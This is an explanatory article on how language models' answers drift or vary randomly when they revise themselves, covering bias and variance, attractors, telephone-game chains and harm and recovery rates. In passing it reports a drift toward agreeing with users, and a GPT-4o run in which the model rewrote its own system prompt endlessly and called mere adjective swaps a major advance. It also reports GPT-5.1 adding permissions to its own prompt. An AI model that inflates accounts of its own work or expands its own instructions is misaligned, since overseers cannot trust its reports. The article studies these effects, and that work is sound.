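# Directional drift and random variation when language models revise their own answers

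## How self-revision works, and what separates drift from noise

A large language model writes an answer one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment partly at random from those its training has made likely. In self-revision, the model drafts an answer, then criticises and rewrites it in a loop, with or without outside information. Coding agents do this when they patch a program and rerun its tests, and developers apply the same loop to essays, plans and forecasts.

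One pass of critique and rewriting is a round, and the sequence of versions from first draft to last is a trajectory. Each round may improve the answer, as developers hope. The rounds may also push every answer in the same direction regardless of the evidence, such as toward agreement with a user or toward weaker claims. Or the versions may vary randomly, so that a second run of the same loop would produce a different final answer. Anyone who relies on revised answers needs to know which of these is happening, because the remedies differ.

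### The loop step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model at the AI company Anthropic criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies, then used the rewrites as training data. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) made this a general procedure that runs while a model is in use and needs no further training. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory, so that an agent playing a text game or writing code could use lessons from a failed attempt in the next one.

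Madaan and colleagues' procedure uses one model and three prompts. The drafting prompt contains the task. The feedback prompt contains the task and the current draft, and asks for comments specific enough to act on, such as advice to replace a slow piece of code with a formula. The rewriting prompt contains the draft and the comments, and asks for a new version. That version goes back into the feedback prompt, and the cycle repeats until it reaches a set number of rounds (at most four in their experiments) or the feedback indicates that the answer needs no more work.

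The results of self-revision therefore depend heavily on how well the critic finds faults. On mathematics problems, 94% of ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, and accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%. Gains were large where faults were easier to spot. On a task that asked for a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, the average score of three models rose from 29.0 for first drafts to 49.7 after three rounds of revision.

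### Who supplies the critique

When a model criticises its own answer without tools, reference answers or human comments, researchers call the process intrinsic self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) treats it as the more direct test of whether a model can recognise its own mistakes, because outside help may account for all of an improvement. The obvious weakness is that the model judges its own work. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, note that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and that internal feedback cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. Developers can also train a model specifically to correct itself, which *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) counts as a separate category.

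An outside critic can be a test suite, a search engine, another model or a person. Tests are the most dependable. A coding agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. The messages are accurate, but the model may still misidentify which part of the program caused the errors. Another model's answer seems to help less than one might expect. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tried up to five rounds of revision on a set of questions and found that a second model's answer helped only in the first round, and only when the second model was stronger. A user who objects to an answer is also a critic, and the objection can reveal what the user wants to hear as well as what is wrong.

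Even perfect criticism does not guarantee a good rewrite. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models up to eight rounds of feedback from a program that reported every remaining violation of explicit rules, such as an exact word count. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model received complete and correct reports, so differences in feedback quality cannot explain that gap. Better first drafts could explain part of it, but large gaps remained when different models revised the same draft.

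### What goes into each round

Loops also differ in how much earlier text they keep. In Constitutional AI, the latest rewrite replaces the original reply, and the next critique starts from that rewrite. Madaan and colleagues append every earlier draft and comment to the prompt, reasoning that a model can then avoid repeating its mistakes. The Reflexion agents usually keep one to three written reflections on past attempts.

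Keeping the history of earlier attempts may not help a model revise its answer. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put one or two wrong solutions into the prompts of 11 models and found that accuracy generally dropped, by 10 to 20% in their summary. On arithmetic puzzles, the new solutions also resembled the wrong ones in structure, even when the prompt stated that the earlier attempt was incorrect. Jiang and colleagues instead deleted the earlier dialogue and left only the current draft and the checker's report. This changed how often models stopped repeating an old output, but it did not reliably raise the final success rate.

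The rounds of a single trajectory are a poor substitute for separate runs because they are not independent observations. The model writes each version with at least the previous one in its prompt, so a misreading in the first draft can survive to the last.

### Defining drift and noise

Drift is a change across rounds that has the same direction on average over many runs, measured on a stated scale. The scale might be agreement with a user, the number of caveats, a stated probability, or the score a model gives its own work. Noise is the variation between runs of the same loop on the same input that averages out to zero. Random word choice produces some of it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system that searches the news, reports other sources, such as one run missing a key piece of information or another relying too heavily on the wrong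 base rate.

The same revisions can score higher on one scale and lower on another. Bai and colleagues scored successive revisions with separate models trained on human preferences, and harmlessness rose with each revision while helpfulness fell. This is drift on both scales, and whether it is an improvement depends on what the reader wants from the reply. Bai and colleagues also caution that such scores become less well calibrated at the high end, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

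Drift can be desirable. The rise from 29.0 to 49.7 on the word-inclusion task is drift, and it is what the designers wanted. Drift can also fade as the text nears a stable answer. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that repeated revision tends toward such answers.

### Four ways to miss, or hit, 60%

Suppose a model has to forecast whether a bill will pass, and a well-informed forecaster would give a probability of 60% on the available evidence. We treat 60% as the right answer whether or not the bill passes. Someone runs the loop many times from scratch, with four rounds in each run, and records the first and last probabilities. The invented figures below show four possible results, using five final answers in place of the many runs a real test would need.

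| What happens | Average first draft | Final answers | Average final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement toward the truth | 45% | 56, 57, 58, 59, 60 | 58% |
| Movement away from the truth | 60% | 48, 49, 50, 51, 52 | 50% |
| Scatter around the truth | 60% | 52, 55, 60, 64, 69 | 60% |
| Scatter around a wrong value | 50% | 42, 45, 50, 54, 59 | 50% |

Two of the loops drift, one upward by 13 points and the other downward by 10. The other two scatter without drifting, since their averages stay where they began. The loop that scatters around 50% is still as wrong as the loop that drifted there, but its error was already present in the first drafts, and four rounds of revision did not correct it. A reader who saw only the final answers could not tell whether revision had caused the error.

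Real loops can easily combine drift and noise. Suppose the first drafts average 60% and the final answers are 42%, 45%, 50%, 54% and 59%. The final answers average 50%, so the loop has drifted down ten points, and they are also widely scattered. One run ends at 59%, almost exactly right, and someone who saw only that run would conclude that revision had done no harm.

It is just as easy to mistake random variation for drift. A single run that falls from 60% to 50% is very weak evidence of drift. The final answers in the two scattered rows have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about six points. If first drafts vary as much, the variation is roughly bell-shaped, and a run's last version is independent of its first, then a loop with no drift would still show a fall of ten points or more in about one run out of eight. Over a hundred runs, the average change would typically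 be within a point of zero.

### Bias, variance and what averaging can remove

Statisticians have names for the two kinds of error in this example. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of individual answers from their own average, and it measures the noise. They add up in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The loop that scatters around 60% has zero bias, and its five answers have a variance of 37.2, so its mean squared error is also 37.2. The loop that scatters around 50% has the same variance but a bias of ten points, so its mean squared error is 10² + 37.2 = 137.2. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, add a term for randomness in the target itself, which is zero when the right value is a fixed number. They also note that the sum is exact only for squared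 error. When answers are only right or wrong, bias and variance can still be distinguished, but they need not add up to the total error in this way.

Drift is how far the average answer moves during revision, whereas bias is how far the average is from the truth at one moment. If the average forecast goes from 60% to 50%, the drift is minus ten percentage points, whatever the truth is. Researchers can therefore measure drift without knowing the right answer, but they cannot tell from drift alone whether the revision loop made the answers better or worse.

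Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged. For the loop that scatters around 60%, averaging ten runs cuts the expected squared error from 37.2 to 3.7. For the loop that scatters around 50%, it cuts the error only from 137.2 to 103.7, and no number of runs will bring it below 100. Averaging also fails to remove drift that has carried a loop away from the truth. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) concludes that a forecaster with little bias and a lot of noise may be attractive if there is budget to run it repeatedly.

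Real forecasts behave much like this, though the available examples are repeated independent forecasts, not rounds of revision. Alur and colleagues scored their system by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A single forecast scored 0.1182 on average, and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. The averaged forecasts were still too close to 50%, as a forecast of 60% would be for an event with a true probability of 85%. A fixed formula that pushed them away from 50% brought the score to 0.1076, so removing part of the bias improved the score more than averaging had.

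Some settings have little noise to remove. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four current models whether late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. About 75% of the 675 trials did, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%. Repeated runs differed by only about two points, so averaging more of them would make the forecast steadier but still too low.

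Averaging also works less well when runs share their mistakes. Cai and colleagues estimate that K correlated runs are equivalent to about K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two runs. At a correlation of 0.3, ten runs are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones and a hundred to 3.3. Adding other models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. When *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) averaged the verdicts of five models acting as judges, the variance shrank toward the direction the models already shared.

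Removing a bias requires outside knowledge of its direction. The formula that improved Alur and colleagues' forecasts moves every probability away from 50%, which helps because their system's forecasts were too close to 50%. It would wrongly raise the forecast for the bill to about 67%, when 60% was already right.

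## Where repeated revision settles

In the bill example, one loop drifted ten points from the truth in four rounds. Small errors in each round can add up to a drift that large. If each round moves the answer a small part of the way toward the same value, the answers end up near that value wherever they started. This value is the loop's resting point, and it may be right or wrong.

### A loop with a pull

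A simple equation describes such a loop:

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(m − x(t)) + noise

Here x(t) is the answer after t rounds and m is the resting point. The pull, k, is the fraction of the distance to m that a round covers on average. The noise has mean zero and standard deviation s, and is independent across rounds.

Suppose again that the right forecast for the bill is 60%. The first draft is exactly right, but revision pulls the forecast toward 50% with k = 0.3 and s = 4 points. The first round covers three tenths of the ten-point gap, so the average forecast falls by 3 points to 57%. The second covers three tenths of the seven points that remain, and the average falls by 2.1 points to 54.9%. In general,

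average after t rounds = m + (1 − k)^t × (x(0) − m)

which gives 50 + 0.7⁵ × 10, or about 51.7%, after five rounds.

The pull also limits how far the runs spread out. Each round adds a variance of 16 but also shrinks earlier deviations to 0.7 of their size, which multiplies their variance by 0.49. After five rounds the variance is 16 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + 0.49³ + 0.49⁴), or about 30.5, and the standard deviation is 5.5 points. Without a pull, earlier deviations don't shrink, so the variance after five rounds is 5 × 16 = 80 and the standard deviation is 8.9 points. Both keep growing for as long as the loop runs.

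| Rounds | Average with pull | Spread with pull | Average without pull | Spread without pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0% | 4.0 | 60% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 54.9% | 4.9 | 60% | 5.7 |
| 5 | 51.7% | 5.5 | 60% | 8.9 |
| 10 | 50.3% | 5.6 | 60% | 12.6 |

After five rounds, one final forecast from each loop is hardly enough to tell them apart, because the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 10 points with the pull and 9 without it. Averaging 100 runs reduces the error to 0.9 points without the pull but only to 8.3 points with it, and almost all of that 8.3 is bias. The pull also makes the runs agree more closely, so agreement between final answers is poor evidence that a loop has stayed near the truth.

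Real loops are more complicated than the equation. A text is not a single number, the pull may change from round to round, and a loop may have several resting points or none. The equation is still useful for identifying what to measure: where the answers are heading, how fast they are moving, and how much they vary along the way.

### Chains that return to their own assumptions

Cognitive science offers one explanation of why a loop would settle. In iterated learning, each learner in a chain learns from examples that the previous learner produced. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to their shared prior, the beliefs they held before seeing any examples. In a related 2007 experiment, chains of people learning a relationship between two quantities arrived at a rising straight line within one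 to four generations, whatever relationship the first participant had seen.

An invented example shows how the evidence gets lost. Learners must judge whether an urn is mostly red or mostly blue, where "mostly" means seven balls in ten. They all start 75% confident that it is mostly red. The first learner sees one ball from the real urn and updates by Bayes' rule. A red ball raises the learner's confidence in red to 87.5%, and a blue ball lowers it to 56%. The learner then picks a colour at random with those probabilities, which statisticians call sampling from the posterior, draws a ball from an urn of the chosen kind, and shows only that ball to the next learner.

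If the real urn is mostly blue, the first learner picks red 66% of the time, the second 74% and the third 75%. If it is mostly red, the figures are 78%, 75% and 75%. By the third learner, the real urn has almost no influence on the answer.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, explain the general result as a case of Gibbs sampling. This is a method for drawing from the joint distribution of two quantities by redrawing each in turn, given the current value of the other. The two quantities here are the hypothesis h and the data d. Suppose one learner's hypothesis follows the prior p(h). The data that this learner generates follow p(d | h), so the pair follows the joint distribution p(d, h). The next learner draws a new hypothesis h′ from p(h′ | d), which leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The new hypothesis therefore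 follows the prior as well:

Σ_d Σ_h p(h′ | d) p(d | h) p(h) = Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′)

Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. It also approaches the prior from any starting point if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other.

Self-revision differs from this because the original question and evidence often stay in the prompt. When they do, and the model treats the previous draft as fresh evidence, the same argument applies with the model's beliefs given the original evidence in place of its prior. The loop settles on the model's own reading of that evidence. If that reading puts the bill at 50%, more rounds will not bring the forecast back to 60%.

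Zhu and Griffiths tested the idea on GPT-4 with 100 chains of 12 rounds each. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and the model answered again. In another task, the model saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the next hundred, and its prediction set the odds for the next ten flips. Most of the coin chains ended close to all heads or all tails, as similar chains of human participants had. For a third task, on cause and effect, the researchers checked whether the prior they had recovered could predict GPT-4's answers to separate questions, and the results gave the idea modest support. In one version of the task, the recovered prior did slightly better than a flat prior (a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85). In the other, its correlation was clearly higher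 (0.79 against 0.72), but its typical error was slightly larger.

### When the model does not sample

The proof requires learners who sample from their posteriors, and language models do not always do so. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a different explanation of the coin result. Suppose a model always predicts the proportion of heads it has just seen, so that seven heads in ten flips leads it to predict 70 in the next hundred. The next ten flips are drawn at random with a 70% chance of heads, and might include six heads or eight, which sets the next prediction. The expected number of heads never changes, but the actual count varies until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays. From a start of seven heads, 70% of chains end at all heads and 30% at all tails. An observer might conclude that the model believes most coins are completely biased, but the procedure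 produces these extremes through random variation, with no average drift toward heads or tails.

Cui and Yu tested this by starting the chains from different values. A sampling chain ends in the same distribution wherever it starts, while the end of a wandering chain depends on its starting value. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of chains ending at all heads rose with the initial number of heads, as the wandering explanation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around 50% heads from every start. In the lifespan task, all six models they tested reached similar distributions whatever the starting age. The same model can therefore settle on one task and only appear to settle on another.

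Learners can also always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. In the urn example, red is still more likely, at 56%, after a blue ball, so every learner would choose red even though its prior probability is only 75%. Ren, Guo and colleagues prove in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that, under their assumptions, such chains tend toward a peak of the prior and lose the prior's spread. A hypothesis that was only slightly less probable at the start can then disappear.

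Their experiments also suggest how outside feedback changes where revision settles. Models had to work out which objects switched on a light, and each generation learned from examples that the previous one had made up. Without checking, the final rules from a version of GPT-3.5 fitted an average of 5.6 of the eight original examples. The average was 6.6 when the model checked its own rule against those examples in each generation, and 7.4 when a separate program did the checking. For Claude 3 Haiku, the averages were 6.4, 7.0 and 7.5. Checking eliminates answers that contradict the evidence, but the model's prior still influences which of the remaining answers it chooses.

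### Abstracts that stop changing

The chains above pass on numbers and examples. For ordinary prose, the most direct evidence comes from *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, which had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference for ten rounds each. The instructions were to make the writing clearer and more concise, keep every claim and number intact, and leave good sentences alone. In each round, the model received only the latest version of the abstract and the title of its paper.

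The researchers measured each edit as the number of single-character changes between two versions divided by the length of the longer one. With the temperature (the setting that controls random word choice) at zero, the average edit fell from 5.9% in the first round to 0.03% in the last. At the default temperature the final edits averaged 0.55%, and this curve fitted the average edit in round t + 1:

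edit size ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first term shrinks to about 40% of its size each round, like the average movement in the pull equation with k near 0.6. The constant 0.0070 is a floor of small, continuing changes and corresponds to the noise. The researchers call this pattern textual relaxation, by analogy with a physical system returning to equilibrium. The curve accounts for 99% of the variation in the averages, but a curve with three adjustable numbers should fit ten steadily falling averages well. The texts themselves are better evidence for a resting point.

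All 50 abstracts reached a soft fixed point at both temperatures, defined as two rounds in a row with an edit below 2% and a change in word count below 3%. This took an average of 1.4 rounds at temperature zero and 2.4 at the default. At temperature zero, all 50 also reached an exact fixed point, a round in which the model returned the text unchanged; at the default, 94% did.

The model sometimes returned an abstract unchanged and then revised it in a later round. At the default temperature this happened to many abstracts, since only 56% went unchanged in the tenth round. Even at temperature zero, the figure was 92%. A fully deterministic model that returns a text unchanged once must do so every time, so some randomness evidently remained.

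These results show that GPT-5.5 eventually stops making changes, but not that it would revise different drafts into the same text. The first round changed only about 6% of the characters, and each abstract's final wording was close to the original. Testing whether drafts converge would require starting from several quite different drafts of the same abstract, much as Cui and Yu varied the first coin count. A separate run on 15 abstracts from 2020 settled just as quickly, but it used abstracts from different papers rather than different drafts of one abstract.

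The researchers also had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare the original, first and tenth versions of ten abstracts. It chose the tenth every time. On a five-point scale, the average clarity score rose from 4.0 to 4.7 after one round and 5.0 after ten, and the model reported no loss of technical meaning. This is only weak evidence that the abstracts improved, because the test used ten texts and one automatic judge. The conciseness score rose by 0.3 in the first round and by another 0.8 over the next nine, when most of the edits were tiny. The higher scores may reflect better writing, or a style that language models tend to share. Expert readers could help to determine which.

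### Loops that settle into a cycle

Repeated revision can also settle into a cycle rather than on a single text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds. The wording soon began to alternate, with each version closely resembling the one two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means an exact two-step cycle, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. The score was 0.86 when the task was polishing a paragraph, which is closer to ordinary revision.

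The alternation persisted when the researchers switched at random among four prompts, and when they rotated four different models. The regularity may come partly from their method, since they generated ten candidates each round and kept the most probable. The cycles still matter for anyone who monitors the size of edits, because each version differs from the last and the edits may never shrink to zero, even though revision is no longer producing anything new.

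Where repeated revision settles, if it settles at all, depends on the prompt as well as the model. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran two loops on the same model and compared the meanings of successive versions. Repeated paraphrasing settled into a stable cluster, but repeated negation neither settled nor alternated steadily between a statement and its opposite. Changing one sentence in the prompt could therefore move the resting point or remove it.

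### Telephone games between models

Experiments modelled on the children's game of telephone come closer to measuring m and k. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 steps, with a fresh copy of the same model at each step and no critique. They tested six models on three tasks: rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it, or continuing it. They ran each text five times, giving 100 chains for every combination of model and task, and automatically measured the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of each text in the chains.

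To locate the resting point, which they call an attractor, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line across chains:

final value = intercept + slope × initial value

A slope of 1 means that the differences between the first drafts survive in full, and a slope of 0 means that they vanish. The attractor's position is intercept / (1 − slope), and its strength is 1 − slope. In the bill example, the slope after five rounds is 0.7⁵ = 0.168 and the intercept is 41.6, so the attractor is at 41.6 / 0.832 = 50, which is the value of m. The method works without a known right answer, as long as the first drafts differ.

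Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and most chains quickly approached zero toxicity. "Continue" produced stronger attractors than "take inspiration", and "rephrase" produced the weakest. Follow-up experiments confirmed this ordering by varying only how much freedom the instruction allowed. The attractors' positions differed between models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B made them longer.

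A pull that is strong over a whole chain can be barely noticeable in a single step. For example, if texts keep only a tenth of their initial differences after 50 steps (a strength of 0.9), a constant pull needs to cover only about 4.5% of the remaining distance at each step. The direction can also be hard to guess from a single step. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

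With Llama 3 8B and 70B, the positivity scores split into a high group and a low group. A straight-line fit gives only one attractor, which could fall between the groups, at a value few texts have. The researchers did check the fits by using the first ten steps to predict the fiftieth, and judged by eye that the predictions worked.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

All of these loops ran for a fixed number of rounds. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let the models decide when to stop. Each model began with an empty system prompt (the instructions a model receives before any user message). It drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted the draft or declared that no further change was needed. Six models each had nine runs: three with no assigned goal, three with instructions to make themselves happier, and three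 with instructions to make themselves better. The usual limit was 20 versions.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in all nine runs, after about three versions on average. GPT-4o stopped in one. Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and it never stopped on its own. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, but about 30% of its distinct words were new in each version. Between versions 49 and 50, the model kept the same eight sections and swapped adjectives, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic". Its output described the result as a major advance.

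To test whether such changes mattered, Stroganov took 20 of GPT-4o's revisions and generated answers to the model's own test questions under the old and new prompts. GPT-4o then judged which answer was better, without knowing which prompt had produced it. In all 20 cases its preference flipped when the order of the answers changed, so it could not reliably tell them apart. The quality of the answers therefore did not detectably change, even though the wording never settled. However, each comparison covered only neighbouring versions. A drift of a few percent per round could go undetected in every such comparison and still add up over a hundred rounds. Comparing the first version directly with the last would test for this better.

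Other models failed to settle in other ways. When told to make itself happier, GPT-5.1 kept adding permissions to feel content, and its prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800 by the twentieth version, with no sign of levelling off. In one run with the same instruction, Gemini 3 Pro cycled loosely through personas such as the Weaver and the Gardener, which returned every four or five versions.

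There are also signs that each model settles on its own kind of final prompt. Stroganov compared the values named in the final prompts, such as honesty and safety, and measured overlap as the share of all named values that two prompts had in common. The overlap averaged 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between different models. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest.

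Stopping early doesn't prove that the prompt is good, either. The Claude models rejected about 70% of their own drafts, compared with 3.6% for GPT-4o, so they could at least end the loop. In the same blind comparison, Opus's new prompt won seven times out of ten and lost once, and most of that improvement came from the first version Opus adopted. Of the six later changes by the two Claude models, two made the prompt better, two made it worse and two made no distinguishable difference.

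### Small edits and wrong answers

Shrinking edits do not show that an answer is getting close to correct. In the pull equation, the average change in each round depends on the distance to the resting point and the strength of the pull, not on the correct answer. The loop that starts at the correct forecast of 60% and drifts toward a resting point of 50% moves by an average of 3.0, 2.1, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.7 points in its first five rounds. A loop with the same pull that starts at 50% and drifts toward a correct resting point of 60% has average changes of exactly the same sizes. A rule that stops revision once edits become small can save money, but it will stop both loops at the same round.

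Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, observed both outcomes in real tasks. They ran four models for 12 turns on 50 problems each in coding, mathematics and scientific ideas. After the first turn, the model saw only its previous output and an instruction such as "improve it". In code, the change in meaning per turn dropped sharply after the second turn and stayed low. Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate on the coding tests started as high as 90%, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length under the vaguer prompts.

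In mathematics the text changed even less per turn than in the other field, where accuracy fell, yet Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2%. Most of the new correct solutions appeared in the last five turns.

Both results need some caution. The coding models no longer saw the original problem, so some rewrites may have failed only because they no longer fitted the surrounding program. In mathematics, a Gemini model graded the answers. When the prompt asked for more detail, it gave Llama 3.1 8B a score of 82% on hard competition problems by the last turn, compared with 76% for Claude, a much larger model. That is surprising enough to raise doubts about the grading. Even with these problems, small edits still don't show that an answer is correct, since the edits looked much the same whether or not the scores were sound.

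A model may stop making changes for reasons unrelated to correctness. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two small models to find and fix bugs in C++ programs, showing them only the current code. Some loops stopped because the model found no more bugs. Others stopped because the model replaced a line with an identical one or proposed to change a line that did not exist. The edit size was zero in each case, but the program could still be wrong.

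Many other loops ended in cycles, especially when the model could fix only one bug at a time. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed a length calculation from l − k + 1 to l − k, then changed it back in the next round, giving a plausible explanation both times. This was a harsh test because the models never saw the problem the program was supposed to solve, and stronger models might do better. But some cycles alternated between a program that passed every test and one that failed, so whether the user got working code depended on whether the loop stopped after an odd or an even number of rounds.

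## How accuracy can fall without a pull toward any particular answer

The programs that alternated between passing and failing their tests were not approaching any final version. Revision can also make a model steadily less accurate without favouring any particular wrong answer. We can see how by recording only whether each answer is right or wrong.

Two numbers then describe a round of revision. The harm rate, h, is the share of right answers that the round makes wrong. The recovery rate, r, is the share of wrong answers that it makes right. If A is the accuracy before the round,

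new accuracy = A × (1 − h) + (1 − A) × r

This is exact for any round in which the changes have been counted. If both rates also stay the same from round to round, the loop is a two-state Markov chain, which means an answer's chance of being correct after the next round depends only on whether it is correct now.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and revision has a harm rate of 5% and a recovery rate of 20%. The first round breaks 45 of the right answers and repairs 20 of the wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%. It falls even though revision repairs wrong answers four times as readily as it breaks right ones. The decline continues until breakages and repairs balance, at

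limit = r / (r + h) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%

At that point each round makes 40 of the 800 right answers wrong and corrects 40 of the 200 wrong ones. The pull equation from the previous section describes the same path, with accuracy as x, the limit as m, and r + h as k. But here only the overall accuracy settles. Individual answers keep changing, and the wrong ones may have nothing in common.

### The base-rate effect

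The same two rates would help a weaker model. If it starts with 600 right answers, the first round breaks 30 and repairs 80, and accuracy rises from 60% to 65% on its way to the same 80%. Revision raises accuracy only when

r / h > A / (1 − A)

The right-hand side is 3 at 75% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, so the more accurate a model's first answers are, the lower the harm rate that repairs can offset. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that at 95% accuracy, even repairing every wrong answer would not make up for a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

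Llama 3.1 70B's results come close to the invented example. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had the model revise its answers to 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a test that asks yes-or-no questions about short passages. Revision corrected 35% of the wrong answers and made only 5.4% of the right ones wrong. But about 89% of the answers were right to begin with, so the model corrected 122 answers and made 159 wrong, and accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points.

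Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to determine the harm rate and the recovery rate. In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-correction. Reitich calculated that revision broke between 8 and 17 of the right answers and repaired between none and all nine of the wrong ones. The harm rate was therefore between 4% and 9%, while the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

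### Two benchmarks for random change

A loop that changes answers at random can behave in quite different ways, depending on where the new answers come from.

When revising, the model may effectively answer the question again from scratch. If it has a probability q of getting a question right, a fresh answer is also right with probability q, so expected accuracy doesn't change. Across a set of questions, breakages and repairs balance on average, and r / h equals A / (1 − A). The break-even rule therefore compares revision with re-asking. At 90% accuracy and a harm rate of 5%, fresh answers would have a recovery rate of 45%. The loop in the first example had a recovery rate of 20%, so it did worse than asking again.

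Alternatively, the model may switch among the options without regard to which is right. Suppose that in each round it replaces a random 10% of its answers to four-option questions, picking each of the other three options equally often. The harm rate is 10%, but the recovery rate is only 3.3%, because two of the three possible replacements for a wrong answer are also wrong. Over many rounds, accuracy moves toward 25%, the score expected from guessing.

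| Rounds | Revision, from 90% | Revision, from 60% | Fresh answers, from 90% | Random switching, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 65.0% | 90% | 81.3% |
| 2 | 85.6% | 68.8% | 90% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 82.4% | 75.3% | 90% | 56.8% |
| 10 | 80.6% | 78.9% | 90% | 40.5% |

Random switching makes accuracy drift downward even though no option attracts the answers, because there are more ways to be wrong than right. The effect is stronger on open-ended questions. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) note in *The Calibration Floor* that a random choice among K options makes a right answer wrong at most (K − 1)/K of the time, or 75% for four options, whereas a random change to a right answer on an open-ended question almost always makes it wrong.

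### Selected answers and the re-asking control

Researchers who want to know whether revision damages right answers often begin by collecting only right answers, which creates a selection artefact. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. About 800 of its first answers will be right. If a researcher keeps only those questions and asks them again, about 160 of the new answers will be wrong. Accuracy appears to fall from 100% to 80%, although the model is as accurate as before. Asking the other 200 questions again would have corrected about 160 wrong answers and offset the loss, but the researcher excluded them.

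The size of the artefact depends on how the errors are distributed. A model that always gets 800 of the questions right and always fails the other 200 also scores 80%, but re-asking would not change any of its right answers to wrong ones. Researchers therefore cannot calculate the correction from accuracy alone and have to run a re-asking control. They start from one set of first answers, have the model criticise and revise them in one arm, and ask the questions again in the other. The difference between the two harm rates is the effect of revision. Tests of whether models abandon right answers when users object need the same control.

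Revising only wrong answers can make revision look more effective than it is. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, and its score rose from 191 to 195. Reitich notes that this procedure could not change any right answers, so GPT-4 must have corrected exactly four of the nine wrong ones. Without a control, we can't tell how many of those four it would have got right just by trying again.

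*Reflection or Re-Generation?* compared self-revision with generating the answer again on 709 four-option mathematics questions, using five models and ten runs of each. Self-revision was not significantly better for four of the models, and it was slightly but significantly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's accuracy went from 80.1% to 78.7%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 94.8% to 95.3%. The comparison could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one. People who revised their own answers to the same questions improved from 83% to 88% on average, so revision can help.

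The paper's explanation is that a model gets no new information about the right answer by rereading its own. This seems too strong for mathematics, where the question already determines the answer and a second attempt lets the model do more calculation. The result is better evidence about these models and prompts than about revision in general.

The same comparison had a different result when the models used the text of a film review to guess the writer's rating on a scale of 1 to 10. All five models did significantly worse after revision than after re-asking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean squared error rose from 1.59 to 2.06. The revised ratings seemed to move toward values the models tend to give by default. That would be a pull of the kind described in the previous section, but the researchers do not rule out other causes.

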